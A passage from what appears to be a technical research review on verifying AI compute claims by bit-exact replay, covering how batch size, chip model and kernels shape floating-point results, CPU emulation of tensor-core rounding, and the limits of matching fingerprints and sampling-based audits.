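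In decode, each request adds only one row, so the batch size alone sets the number of rows. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, gave the same numbers, probably because kernels work with multiples of a size that suits the tensor cores. The same batch sizes matched for every prompt of a given length. Matches became rarer as the text grew, because attention adds up more terms and the library may divide those sums differently. Longer texts therefore made batch size easier to detect in decode, although they made it harder to detect in prefill.

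The limit of 4,000 tokens is specific to these models, chips and software versions, and a verifier would have to measure it again for others. It could affect a large share of ordinary traffic, since the average prompt on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, had about 5,400 tokens in late 2025, according to figures Cankaya cites. A prover could add unreported requests to a prefill batch of such prompts without changing the floating-point values.

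Even for requests where batch size affects the results, a single comparison can miss a change in it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) ran the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes and orders, using vLLM's default settings on an H200, and compared all the logits for the first new token. For Llama-3.1-8B, 177 of 296 comparisons (60%) matched in every bit and so would have missed the change. For Gemma3-4B, only 70 matched. A verifier that checks many decode steps has many more chances to detect a wrong batch size.

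In Cankaya's tests, the content of other users' requests never affected the first request, which fits the observations of Gond and colleagues on batches of constant shape. The length of those requests can matter, because some servers pad every request in a batch to the length of the longest, so one long request can change the shape for all. *BlockLock* varied the other requests in the batch on three types of GPU. With ordinary padding, only 53% of the pairs of generated answers agreed. When the software kept the shape fixed, all the pairs agreed, and the 20 highest logits matched in every bit.

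### How far apart different chips are

A verifier may not own the chip model that the prover declares. To see how much the chip matters, Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B on seven GPU products with the same 1,134-token prompt, in FP16 and with a batch size of 1. The table gives the L2 distances between the hidden states after prefill. It groups products that gave identical results. One group contains two versions of the A100, and the other contains two versions of the H100 and the H200.

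| | A100 | A40 | H100 and H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| A40 | 0.496 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.456 |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0 |

The H200 has different memory from the H100 but the same arithmetic circuits, so the two form one equivalence class in this test. The A100 and A40 fall into different classes, although both use NVIDIA's Ampere architecture. They are an exception to Cankaya's explanation, which attributes every non-zero distance to a boundary between architectures. NVIDIA's finer classification, compute capability, fits better, since it is 8.0 for the A100, 8.6 for the A40, and 9.0 for both the H100 and H200. A verifier should still determine equivalence classes by experiment, because GPUs that match at one prompt length may differ at another.

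The size of a distance is also weak evidence of which chip the prover used. The A100 and A40 share an architecture, but the A100's results were closer to those of the L40S, which has a different one. The distances depend on the kernels as well as the chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels for a model's linear layers that give identical bits on NVIDIA's Ampere, Ada and Hopper architectures. With such kernels, those layers would no longer contribute to the chip's fingerprint.

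### Detecting a setting from another chip

If the verifier replays a request on a different chip, even an honest prover's numbers will not match. A wrong setting is then detectable only if it adds noticeably to the difference between the chips. Cankaya measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖y_claimed − y_replayed‖ / Δ_hardware

The numerator is the average L2 distance when the two runs use different settings on different chips. The denominator, Δ_hardware, is the average distance when only the chips differ. Most of the tests compared an A100 with an H100.

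| Setting that differs | SNR in prefill | SNR in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization format (AWQ or GPTQ, both 4-bit) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention method (eager, SDPA or FlashAttention-2) | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size (nine sizes from 1 to 17) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tensor parallelism (1, 2 or 4 GPUs) | 0.90 | not given |

A ratio near 1 means that a replay with the wrong setting is about as far from the prover's numbers as a replay with the right one, so the verifier cannot tell from the distance whether the chip alone caused it. To see why, suppose each setup produces the exact result plus a rounding error of typical size σ, and the errors on the two chips are unrelated. The distance between their results is then about √(σ² + σ²), or 1.41σ. A new batch size replaces one error with another of about the same size, so the distance stays at about 1.41σ. A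 replay can therefore detect a change only if it adds an error much larger than σ.

The ratio for quantization is high mainly because AWQ and GPTQ turn the same original weights into different 4-bit values, so a replay with the wrong format runs a slightly different network. Rounding order contributes little. Switching Marlin off keeps the same weights and changes only the kernel, and the ratio drops to about 1. Replay on another chip can therefore support the output claim, but it can't check most of the details in the setup claim.

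Attention is the main exception, because the weights stay the same. SDPA is PyTorch's built-in attention function. Eager attention computes the full table of scores between tokens, while FlashAttention-2 computes it in blocks and keeps running totals. In the post, Cankaya calls such changes of algorithm "qualitatively different math". But the methods would give the same result in exact arithmetic, so the difference must come from where and how often each one rounds or approximates.

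The decode figure of 1.03 is better evidence than the prefill figure that a change of chip hides the batch size. The test used texts of 10,000 tokens, and at that length batch size had stopped affecting prefill even on a single chip model. Both figures are averages, and the table does not give their spread. A verifier might detect a 3% increase by pooling many requests, but it would need to know the honest distance for that model, text length and pair of chips to within less than 3%.

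In another test, which used only A100s, Cankaya generated text in decode at different batch sizes and then replayed it in a single prefill pass, as Token-DiFR does to save time. The ratio was 0.98, so the batch size was undetectable even though the chips matched. The difference between prefill and decode hid it, just as the difference between chips did in the other tests. To check the batch size, a verifier therefore has to repeat the decode steps one by one.

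### Independent evidence

All these replay experiments are the work of one author and cover only inference on NVIDIA GPUs. Cankaya's institute reports that the paper won a Best Paper award at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, but no other group appears to have repeated the full set of experiments. Several groups have tested parts of it with other software.

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, ran a benchmark of 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines. They hashed the logits and tokens, and all hashes matched across 10,000 runs. None matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. These results agree with Cankaya's, but they come from a company testing its own product. It used custom kernels that fix the reduction order, so the results do not show that unmodified vLLM produces identical values on every run. The company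 also found that faulty memory made some runs differ until it turned on the GPUs' error correction, so a mismatch can have an innocent physical cause.

*BlockLock* reports less favourable evidence. It ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with one prompt, a batch size of 1 and no random sampling. With the default attention kernels from cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural-network library, repeated runs produced different texts. In one case, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, one rounding step in bfloat16, and this reversed the order of the two leading tokens. With those kernels disabled, every run gave identical logits.

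The researchers did not identify the mechanism, which could be atomic addition. The result does not contradict Cankaya's measurements, which may not have used those kernels, but it makes the general conclusion less certain. Randomness also occurs outside a few kernels for integer weights. A verifier should check that the declared combination of chip and software reproduces its own results before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

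### What the prover has to record

For software without atomic additions, Cankaya lists five facts that a verifier needs for an exact replay:

1. The chip model.
2. The exact model weights, in the quantized form that the server used.
3. The way the prover divided the model among its GPUs, separately for prefill and decode.
4. The versions of all relevant software, including any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each forward pass.

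The first four rarely change while a server is running, so the prover can declare them once. The fifth changes constantly, but declaring it takes only one integer per pass. The list covers only what affects the logits, so the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the seed to check the choice of tokens. The verifier does not necessarily need the prover's chip, since Cankaya also built a program that reproduces the rounding on a CPU.

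Many servers combine prefill and decode in the same forward pass, and Cankaya notes that the prover must then record each request's phase and text length in addition to the single integer. Servers also often split a long prompt into chunks, and they reuse stored results when two prompts begin with the same text. Measurements by Qin and colleagues suggest that a complete log would include the chunk boundaries and the source of any reused results. With vLLM's default settings and Llama-3.1-8B, only 49 of 90 comparisons between different chunk sizes matched in every bit. Only 3 of 14 comparisons matched between a prompt computed from the start and one for which the server reused results.

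A prover cannot safely omit the batch size from its log just because it has switched on a batch-invariant mode. In the same tests, results with vLLM's version of that mode matched in all 296 batch comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, but for Gemma3-4B they matched in 193 with one set of attention kernels and 242 with another.

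## Reproducing GPU rounding exactly on a CPU

When a verifier replays a request on a different chip model, the difference between the chips hides the effect of most settings, including the batch size. The verifier could buy every chip model that a prover might declare, or it could imitate the declared chip's rounding on an ordinary CPU. A program can imitate any rounding rule by doing each addition in whole numbers, which need no rounding, and then dropping exactly the digits that the GPU would have dropped. Such a program, called an emulator, is slow, and its author has to know the GPU's rules exactly. Researchers have worked out the unpublished rules of NVIDIA's tensor cores by running carefully chosen numbers through the chips.

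### Test inputs that reveal the rules

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of such tests. Two of the four researchers, Dan Boneh and Megha Srivastava, had earlier designed the training protocol in which the prover logs its rounding directions. A verifier that can reproduce the prover's rounding on a CPU does not need that log.

The tests call a single tensor-core instruction, which multiplies two tiles of 16 by 16 numbers and adds the result to a third tile, the accumulator. Each number in the result is therefore a sum of 17 terms, namely 16 products and the number already in the accumulator. The researchers first checked that the tensor core does not round the products. They multiplied 2,047 by 2,047, which needs as many digits as any product of two FP16 numbers, and got exactly 4,190,209.

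To find the order of addition, they chose a group of the 17 terms and ran the instruction twice. The terms in the group were large numbers that cancelled out in one run and zeros in the other. The terms outside the group were tiny in both runs. If the tensor core finishes adding the group before it adds anything else, the large numbers cancel first and both runs give the same result. If it adds a tiny term together with the large ones, the tiny term is lost and the results differ.

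The researchers tried every possible group. On NVIDIA's Ampere architecture, used in the A100, the only group of several terms that left the result unchanged was the accumulator and the first eight products. The tensor core must therefore add these nine terms first and then add the other eight products to their total. On the newer Hopper architecture, used in the H100, the tensor core adds all 17 terms in one step.

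Most of the remaining tests add two products that cancel each other and a third, very small product, so the exact sum is the small product. The table gives the results for FP16 on Ampere.

| Products | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻²⁴ | The tensor core keeps 24 binary places after the point |
| 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵ | 0 | It does not keep a 25th |
| 1, −1 and 0.75 × 2⁻²⁴ | 0 | It cuts off the extra digits, since rounding to the nearest value would give 2⁻²⁴ |
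| 2.25, −2.25 and 2⁻²⁴ | 2⁻²⁴ | It does not normalise products before adding them |
| 2.25 × 2²⁴ and 3 | 2.25 × 2²⁴ | It also cuts off extra digits when it converts the total to 32 bits |

Normalising a number means shifting it so that exactly one digit is before the binary point. The researchers obtained 2.25 by multiplying 1.5 by 1.5. Normalised, it becomes 1.125 × 2¹, and aligning the other products with that higher power of two would have pushed 2⁻²⁴ out of range. In the last row, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 4 apart, so rounding to nearest would have raised the total by 4.

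Subnormal numbers are too close to zero for a format to store with its full number of significant digits. The tensor core accepts them but does not normalise their products either. A small product can then have the exponent of a larger one, which makes other small terms more likely to be lost from the sum.

Bfloat16 needed extra tests because its range is much wider than FP16's, so a product can be too large or too small for the 32-bit format. On Ampere, products of 2¹²⁸ and −2¹²⁸ cancelled correctly and left a third product intact, although both are too large for the 32-bit format. If the total is still too large at the end of a step, the result is infinity. Subtracting a product of 2⁻¹⁵⁶ changed a result, even though the smallest positive 32-bit number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹.

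*Hawkeye* covers the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace architectures (the last includes the L40S) and three number formats (FP16, bfloat16 and an 8-bit floating-point format). In tests on 100,000 random pairs of 16-by-16 tiles, the CPU program matched the GPU in every bit. The researchers also claim complete success for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which took between 41 and 53 seconds each on an Apple M4 Pro processor.

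Knowing which GPU the prover used is enough to reproduce a single instruction, but a larger multiplication chains many instructions together in an order that the kernel determines. The researchers, who write that a verifier needs to know only the GPU, knew this order because they had written their test kernels themselves. They left both attention and the integration of their program into a complete model to future work.

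### One block by hand

These tests lead to a simple description of what a tensor core does in each step:

1. It multiplies the pairs of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent (power of two) among the products and the running total.
3. It shifts all the terms to line up with that exponent and cuts off every digit beyond a fixed number of places.
4. It adds what remains as whole numbers.
5. It normalises the sum and cuts it down to 32 bits.

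Cankaya built an emulator of language-model inference on this arithmetic, using measurements by Khattak and Mikaitis and by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*. To see how much a single binary place can matter, consider the FP16 product that *Hawkeye* uses to introduce the problem:

(65,504, 1, −65,504, 1) · (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001)

The large products cancel, so the exact answer is 0.002. The nearest FP16 value to 0.001 is about 0.0010004, so the four products are 65,504, 0.0010004, −65,504 and 0.0010004. The running total starts at zero.

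The largest exponent is 15, because 65,504 lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. An A100 keeps 24 binary places below that, so the smallest unit it can represent in this step is 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or 1/512. In these units, 65,504 is 33,538,048. The small product is 0.512 units, which becomes 0 when the fraction is cut off. The sum is

33,538,048 + 0 − 33,538,048 + 0 = 0

An H100 keeps one more place, so its unit is 1/1,024. The small product is now 1.024 units, which becomes 1:

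67,076,096 + 1 − 67,076,096 + 1 = 2

Two units are 0.00195, or 0.0020 to four decimal places. The H100 gets nearly the right answer and the A100 loses it completely.

Badash and colleagues, however, report a result of 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. They attribute the discrepancy to undocumented differences between chips, such as the rounding method and the order of accumulation, but do not trace it further. The A100 result does not fit their own model of Ampere, which gives 0, and they found that Ada Lovelace follows the same scheme, so an L40S and an A100 should agree. Their Hopper model gives 0.0020, so the paper may name the wrong chip. Or the A100 may have used a different kernel, since any method that adds the two large products to each other first also gives 0.0020.

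### How well researchers know the hardware

Khattak and Mikaitis studied eleven NVIDIA GPUs. They argue that targeted tests alone are not enough, because they find only the features a researcher has thought of. They built a software model from the test results, compared it with the real chip on up to ten million random inputs, and examined every mismatch for a rule they had missed. They corrected the model and repeated the comparison until no mismatches remained. Software can run the comparisons, but an expert still has to interpret each mismatch.

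Khattak and Mikaitis learned of one rule only after a user of their software reported a mismatch on GitHub. When all the products are extremely small and the accumulator is zero, an A100 aligns them to an exponent of −132, and an H100 to −133, rather than to the largest exponent among the products. *Hawkeye* gives the same two limits. No test of this kind is exhaustive. Khattak and Mikaitis calculate that a sum of only 16 products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs.

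Xie and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, used a different method to find the order of addition. They made one term a very large number X, another −X, and all the others the same tiny number y. Any y added before X and −X cancel is lost, while those added afterwards survive, so dividing the result by y gives how many were added after the cancellation. By moving X and −X to different positions, they could reconstruct the whole order. Their simulator, *MMA-Sim*, is about 2,800 lines of Python and covers eight NVIDIA architectures and two from AMD. It matched the hardware on more than a million random sets of matrices for each instruction.

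The table gives the rules for 16-bit inputs with a 32-bit total, and the result they predict for the four-element product. The NVIDIA measurements are from Khattak and Mikaitis. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) provides the measurements for AMD's MI100, which apply to FP16.

| Chip | Products per step | Binary places kept | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
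| V100 | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 | 0.00195 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | all | 0.00200 |

According to these measurements, the tensor cores of the A100 and the L40S behave identically on 16-bit inputs. Yet the two chips gave clearly different numbers when Cankaya ran the same FP16 model on both. The difference must come from other parts of the computation, such as the kernels that cuBLAS selects for each chip or the circuits for exponentials and square roots. A verifier that emulated only the tensor cores could not tell the two chips apart or predict the output of either.

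Even the chip and the number format do not always determine the rounding within one instruction. On an H100, one instruction for 8-bit floating-point numbers first converts them to FP16 and uses the 16-bit tensor core, which keeps 25 places. Another instruction, specific to Hopper, uses a true 8-bit tensor core that keeps only 13. Emulating a kernel therefore requires knowing which instruction it contains.

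### From one instruction to a whole model

Cankaya's emulator, written in C and Python, reproduces a forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. The model has 36 blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Both parts consist mainly of projections, which are multiplications by a weight matrix. The emulator includes tensor-core settings for the Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper and Blackwell architectures. It also imitates everything the software adds on top of the tensor cores.

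The largest task is to add the products of each projection in the right order. Cankaya started with CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library of matrix kernels. By default, its kernels go through the products from first to last and pass the running total from one tensor-core instruction to the next. The order matters more than in ordinary addition because the running total also takes part in the alignment. Suppose an A100 adds eight products of 2⁻²⁵ to a running total of 1. The smallest unit is 2⁻²⁴, so all eight are lost and the total stays at 1. If the running total is 1 − 2⁻²⁴ instead, the unit is half as large and all eight are kept, which gives 1 + 2⁻²³, a larger result from a smaller starting value. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*, an earlier study of the V100, T4 and A100, identified this effect in adders that do not normalise their intermediate results.

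The emulator also has to convert numbers to bfloat16 at the same points as the GPU, such as after each projection and before attention. Cankaya compared the 32-bit totals as well as the converted numbers, because the conversion could have hidden small errors in the emulator.

For exponentials, reciprocals and square roots, the emulator uses lookup tables instead of imitating the GPU's circuits. Cankaya made the tables by running the relevant instructions on the GPU for every possible input and saving the results. The table for the exponential function covers every 32-bit number and takes up 4 gigabytes. Creating the tables requires access to the chip, but a verifier can then use them without a GPU. For the sines and cosines that encode word positions, the emulator has to follow NVIDIA's software library instead of the CPU's.

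The compiler, which translates a kernel's source code into machine instructions, can also change the rounding. RMSNorm, for example, rescales a token's activations to a standard size. Its source code contains a division, but the compiler replaces it with multiplication by the reciprocal, which rounds differently. RMSNorm also adds up the squares of the activations, and parallel threads combine their partial sums in an order that has changed between versions of PyTorch. Reading the source code is therefore not enough to write an exact emulator.

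FlashAttention-2, the attention kernel in these tests, was the most complicated part. Attention turns a list of scores S₁, S₂, … into weights by raising 2 to the power of each score and dividing by the total. To keep the numbers within range, the kernel first subtracts the largest score. But it reads the scores one block at a time, so the largest score so far, m, can change. Each time it does, the kernel has to rescale its running total l:

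l_new = l_old · 2^(m_old − m_new) + Σ 2^(S_j − m_new)

The sum covers the scores in the new block. The compiler merges the multiplication by the scale factor with the addition of the first new term, so the GPU rounds once instead of twice. The emulator reproduces this by computing the step in 64 bits and rounding the result once. The kernel also uses the weights to add information from earlier tokens to a running total carried from block to block. The accumulator for this multiplication does not start at zero, and its contents affect which digits the tensor core cuts off.

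Cankaya could find all these details one by one because the errors were roughly additive. Each corrected mismatch reduced the remaining difference from the GPU.

Ordinary PyTorch programs use cuBLAS, a closed library, instead of CUTLASS. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS chooses a kernel for matrices of a given shape, so the emulator relies on a catalogue. For each chip model, a program queries cuBLAS for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape and number format, and records the result. A neural network's weight matrices have only a few shapes, so the program mainly has to go through the possible text lengths, which takes minutes. A catalogue of hundreds of thousands of shapes takes up only a few megabytes. Cankaya assigned each kernel in the catalogue to one of four reduction orders, which the emulator follows. The choice of kernel also depends on the cuBLAS version, so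 a verifier would need a catalogue for each version that provers declare.

### Results for Qwen3-4B

Cankaya compared numbers from the emulator, a GPU running CUTLASS kernels, and the neural network running normally on a GPU with cuBLAS. If the emulator matches CUTLASS but not the normal run, its version of the chip's arithmetic is probably right and the mismatch comes from the normal run using a different kernel.

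For the feed-forward part, the emulator matched CUTLASS exactly on all four GPU types tested (A100, L40, L40S and H100), in both the 32-bit totals and the bfloat16 numbers. The comparison covered six intermediate results, from the first projections to the final output, so two errors could not cancel each other unnoticed. For an 8,000-token text, a single projection produced almost 78 million numbers to compare.

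Cankaya tested the attention part on an A100 with a 4,000-token text and found no differences in 71 million numbers. CUTLASS and cuBLAS gave the same results in this test, so Cankaya did not need the catalogue for it.

The catalogue made a difference in other cases. Without it, on an L40 with a text of 256 tokens, 71.0% of the numbers in the down projection, the last projection in the feed-forward part, differed from those of the normal model, mostly by only one or two units in the last place. With 8,000 tokens, the share was 37.6% on the L40, while an A100 and an H100 showed no differences. For shorter texts, the table gives the share of bfloat16 numbers that differed from cuBLAS when the catalogue was used.

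| Chip | 100 tokens | 250 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L40S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H100 | 37.9% in the down projection | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results do not include the L40, where the mismatch had been largest. The L40S has the same architecture, so success on the L40 is likely but not proven.

The failure on the H100 came from a group of proprietary kernels called nvjet, which cuBLAS sometimes selects on Hopper chips for texts of fewer than 250 tokens. The kernels give the same results on every run, but nobody outside NVIDIA has published the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya suggests recovering the order with test inputs, as researchers did for the tensor cores. Running the H100 in its confidential-computing mode, which shields data on the chip from outside access, did not change the result.

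Cankaya calls the nvjet kernels an edge case because the problem disappears with longer texts, which is reasonable for prefill. In decode, however, each request adds only one row to the matrix, and many servers process fewer than 250 requests at a time. If cuBLAS also selects kernels by matrix shape in decode, it could use nvjet kernels for much of a server's work. The published tests do not settle this because they cover only forward passes over fixed-length texts, not decode steps. They also compare the emulator with Hugging Face Transformers rather than a serving program such as vLLM.

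Most of the tests covered one part of one block at a time, with the correct numbers as input. Testing the complete model is more demanding, because an error in any block carries over into all the later ones. Cankaya ran this test on an A100 with texts of 32 and 250 tokens, from the token lookup through all 36 blocks to the final scores, and again found no differences. This is strong evidence that a whole language model can be emulated exactly, but it covers only one small model on one type of chip, and both texts are far shorter than a typical prompt.

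### Models, chips and computations still to emulate

Most leading language models are mixture-of-experts models, and nobody has yet shown bit-exact emulation of one. Cankaya read the source code for such a layer in Hugging Face Transformers and expects emulation to work. In that code, a small router scores the experts with a matrix multiplication and an exponential function, selects the highest scores and normalises them. Each expert is an ordinary feed-forward network, and the software adds up the experts' outputs in a fixed order. The emulator already reproduces all of these operations except the selection of the highest scores, which involves no rounding. But vLLM replaces this code with a fused kernel that processes several experts together, and an emulator would have to follow that kernel's order of addition. A tiny error in the router scores could also send a token to a different expert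 when two scores are nearly equal.

For chips from other manufacturers, researchers have so far modelled only the arithmetic units. Khattak and colleagues reproduced the matrix cores of three generations of AMD data-centre GPUs, from the MI100 to the MI300X, and their results matched the hardware on ten million sets of random inputs. The generations follow different rules. For 16-bit inputs, the MI100 adds the products in each group exactly and rounds only at the end. The MI200 series, which came next, does not support subnormal numbers in FP16. Xie and colleagues found that the MI300 generation rounds asymmetrically, which can bias results in some conditions.

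Published descriptions of these chips have also needed correction. An earlier study reported that the MI100 keeps three extra binary places, but Khattak and colleagues found that it keeps all binary places. Their results also partly differ from *MMA-Sim*'s description, although they agree with the code that Xie and colleagues released. A verifier should therefore test any model of a chip against the real chip before relying on it. To emulate a language model running on AMD hardware, a verifier would also have to reproduce AMD's special functions and attention kernels, and catalogue how its matrix library chooses kernels.

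Training is the largest gap. The abstract of *Hawkeye* mentions training as well as inference, but its experiments cover only individual matrix multiplications, and Cankaya's emulator covers only the forward pass. An emulator for training would need the backward-pass kernels and the order in which chips combine their gradients. It could not predict the result of atomic additions. FlashAttention-3 uses these in parts of its backward pass on Hopper chips, though it also has a deterministic setting. Emulating training exactly would therefore require the prover to choose deterministic kernels, as DeepSeek has done for its own reasons.

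## What a matching fingerprint proves and where it fails

A replay that matches in every bit shows that the declared model, run on the declared input in the declared setup, gives exactly the numbers in the prover's record. It does not show that certain machines carried out this computation, which is what the prover claims. Karvonen and colleagues similarly note in *DiFR* that matching activations show only that a forward pass with this result exists. Before concluding that the computation took place, the verifier has to consider how else the prover could have obtained the same numbers.

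### The hash of one late tensor

A prover could not store every activation tensor for later comparison. Cankaya therefore proposes keeping a hash of a single tensor from late in the computation, such as the hidden state at the last layer and last token of a long text. This tensor depends on all the earlier tokens through attention. A different model or an altered prompt will almost always change at least one of its bits, and therefore the whole hash. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that two different tensors happen to share a hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A match is therefore very strong evidence that the prover used the declared model and input. It does not show how the next token was chosen, because that happens after this tensor is computed.

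A matching hash cannot identify a unique setup, however long the hash is, because all setups in one equivalence class produce the same tensor and therefore the same hash. Since the H100 and H200 gave identical hidden states in Cankaya's test, a prover could declare one and use the other. This matters to a verifier that wants to know how much work a site can do, because the two products have different memory. A match also cannot show how many chips took part if the prover used pipeline parallelism, which leaves the numbers unchanged.

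The verifier must also be sure that it is replaying the data the prover committed to. Xia and colleagues tested this with their bit-exact replay system for auditing fine-tuning by removing the links between the record and the data one at a time. Without the link to the model's identity, a prover could swap the base model unnoticed. Without the link to the training batches, it could use data it had never committed to, and without the link to the saved checkpoints, it could forge a checkpoint. Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent these substitutions, because the verifier repeats the wrong computation exactly.

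### Imitating the declared chip

A fingerprint shows which rounding rules a computation followed, but any machine that follows the same rules leaves the same fingerprint. Cankaya's emulator, which runs on a CPU, can predict an A100's results, so a prover could use another machine, declare an A100 and pass the replay. It might do this to hide undeclared chips or to free the declared ones for other work.

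*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using rounding differences as a signature of a class of GPU, to discourage a worker from forwarding a verifier's challenge to an unapproved machine. The paper calls the signature "not a secure binding". The worker produces it by running a fixed routine on a fixed input, so anyone who knew the approved chip's result could presumably supply it from a different chip.

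One reply is that imitation is slow. The times Badash and colleagues report for their CPU program imply only about 3 billion operations per second. A verifier can tolerate this speed because it replays each selected computation only once. But a prover that commits to its records before learning which ones the verifier will select has to imitate all the work it wants to misattribute. For a whole data centre, the imitation would take far more computing power than it could free up.

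This is a good argument against large-scale forgery with today's emulators, but a prover may need to forge only a few records, or may have days to prepare them before it has to commit. Emulators will probably also become faster, which would speed up forgery as well as the verifier's replay. Badash and colleagues leave a GPU version that uses integer arithmetic to future work, and neither their program nor Cankaya's has been optimised for speed.

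One chip can sometimes imitate another without an emulator. The tensor cores of the A100 and the L40S follow the same rules for 16-bit inputs, and some kernels give identical results on several architectures. With suitable software, one chip might therefore reproduce much of another's fingerprint at close to normal speed. It is not known how well this would work for a complete model.

The verifier can make it harder for the prover to prepare a fingerprint in advance. Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) suggests that the verifier send the prover a fresh random number, which determines how the prover condenses its activations into a fingerprint. The prover cannot calculate the fingerprint before the number arrives. But it could have calculated and stored the activations earlier, so the random number only proves that the prover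 performed the final step, which takes little compute, after the number arrived.

A verifier that replays requests on commercial GPUs has a similar problem, because a compromised replay machine with access to the expected result could return it without running the computation. In Cankaya's draft, a small trusted device sends the replay machine only the inputs and compares the machine's output with the prover's result.

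### When the work ran and what else ran

Replay works because the same setup produces the same numbers whenever it runs, so the numbers don't show when the computation took place. A prover can compute results in advance, or copy them from an earlier run, and claim they were produced during an hour when its chips were doing something else. A commitment proves only that the result existed by the time the verifier received the hash.

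A match also does not show that the chip did no other work. If a chip's declared work for one day takes 15 hours, every record can match even though the chip spent the other nine hours on an undeclared job. The results for CUDA streams in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* imply that the second job can even run at the same time. The claim that the chip did only the declared work therefore needs other evidence, such as records of network traffic.

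Replay can still help the verifier estimate how busy the chips were. Once it has confirmed the kernels, the batch sizes and the way the prover divided the model, it can calculate roughly how much time and memory the declared jobs needed and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Cankaya's draft calls this resource accounting and mentions ongoing, unpublished work on it. But a prover could secretly use a faster kernel that adds numbers in the same order as the declared one. The results would match, and the verifier would overestimate how long the declared work took.

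### What batch-invariant kernels hide

Adding an undeclared request to a small decode batch takes little extra time, but with ordinary kernels the changed rounding would usually reveal it. The prover can avoid this by running hidden requests in a separate batch, but then the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for each step. Sensitivity to batch size therefore makes this kind of hidden work take more GPU time but doesn't prevent it.

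Batch-invariant kernels, such as those of Thinking Machines Lab and DeepSeek, make replay easier because the verifier can rerun any request alone. They also remove an obstacle to cheating, because the fingerprint no longer depends on batch size. A declared request gives the same numbers in a batch of 32 as in a batch of 48, so an operator could add 16 undeclared requests without changing the declared request's fingerprint. To keep batch size detectable, a verifier would have to ask a company like DeepSeek to give up kernels that it adopted for its own engineering reasons.

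Cankaya proposes requiring kernels whose results depend on the property the verifier wants to check, but does not give a design. Ordinary kernels only partly meet this requirement for batch size, because some changes in batch size do not affect the results. A purpose-built kernel could use a different reduction order for every batch size.

It would still be hard to stop the prover from cheating with such a kernel, because the prover controls the software and could run 48 requests with the kernel set to add numbers as it would for 32. Ordinary libraries have the same weakness if the operator can override their choice of kernel. Xin and colleagues have already fixed such choices in advance, for legitimate reasons and with little loss of speed. The verifier would therefore need either a way to check which software is running or a kernel with which the prover would lose more than it gained by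 imitating another batch size.

Even when the rounding reveals the batch size, it doesn't reveal what the requests contained. A prover could truthfully report a batch of 48 and invent the contents of 16 of the requests. Those false entries would be in the prover's records, where the verifier might select them for replay.

### How many records to check

Suppose a proportion p of the prover's records is false and the verifier checks k records chosen at random. Each one is honest with probability 1 − p, so all of them are honest with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of selecting at least one false record is therefore

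P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P does not depend on the total number of records, as long as that number is much larger than k, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. In Cankaya's example, 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200 sequences, each a prompt and its answer, which gives P = 96%.

This result assumes that the 3,200 checks are independent, but the sequences in the example come from only 50 batches of 64. If the prover falsifies whole batches, the verifier has 50 independent chances to find a false one, not 3,200. The probability of detection is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. This figure is not in the paper but follows from the same formula, as does the first row of the table. The other rows are from Cankaya's draft, rounded.

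| Independent checks | Detection if 1% of records are false | Detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% |

If the verifier continued to check whole batches, it would need about 3,000 of them to reach 95%, which is 60 times as many. Choosing each sequence from a different batch would be better. On a GPU, the verifier would have to run a full batch for every selected sequence, although it could fill the other places with dummy text. An emulator could in principle compute only the selected sequence, using the reduction order for the declared batch size, so spreading the sample across batches would add little computation.

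The formula also assumes that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check does so only with probability q, the formula should use pq in place of p. The results of Qin and colleagues for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that q is about 0.4 when the batch has changed and only one token is checked. If 0.1% of records gave false batch sizes, even 3,200 independent checks would then have only a 72% chance of detecting at least one. Checking more tokens of each answer would raise this figure.

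More seriously, the formula covers only records that exist. The verifier cannot select a computation that the prover never logged, so a 96% probability of detecting false records does not apply to unrecorded work.

### What an audit costs

Cankaya estimates the cost of replay using the common rule that a forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter per token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens, this gives

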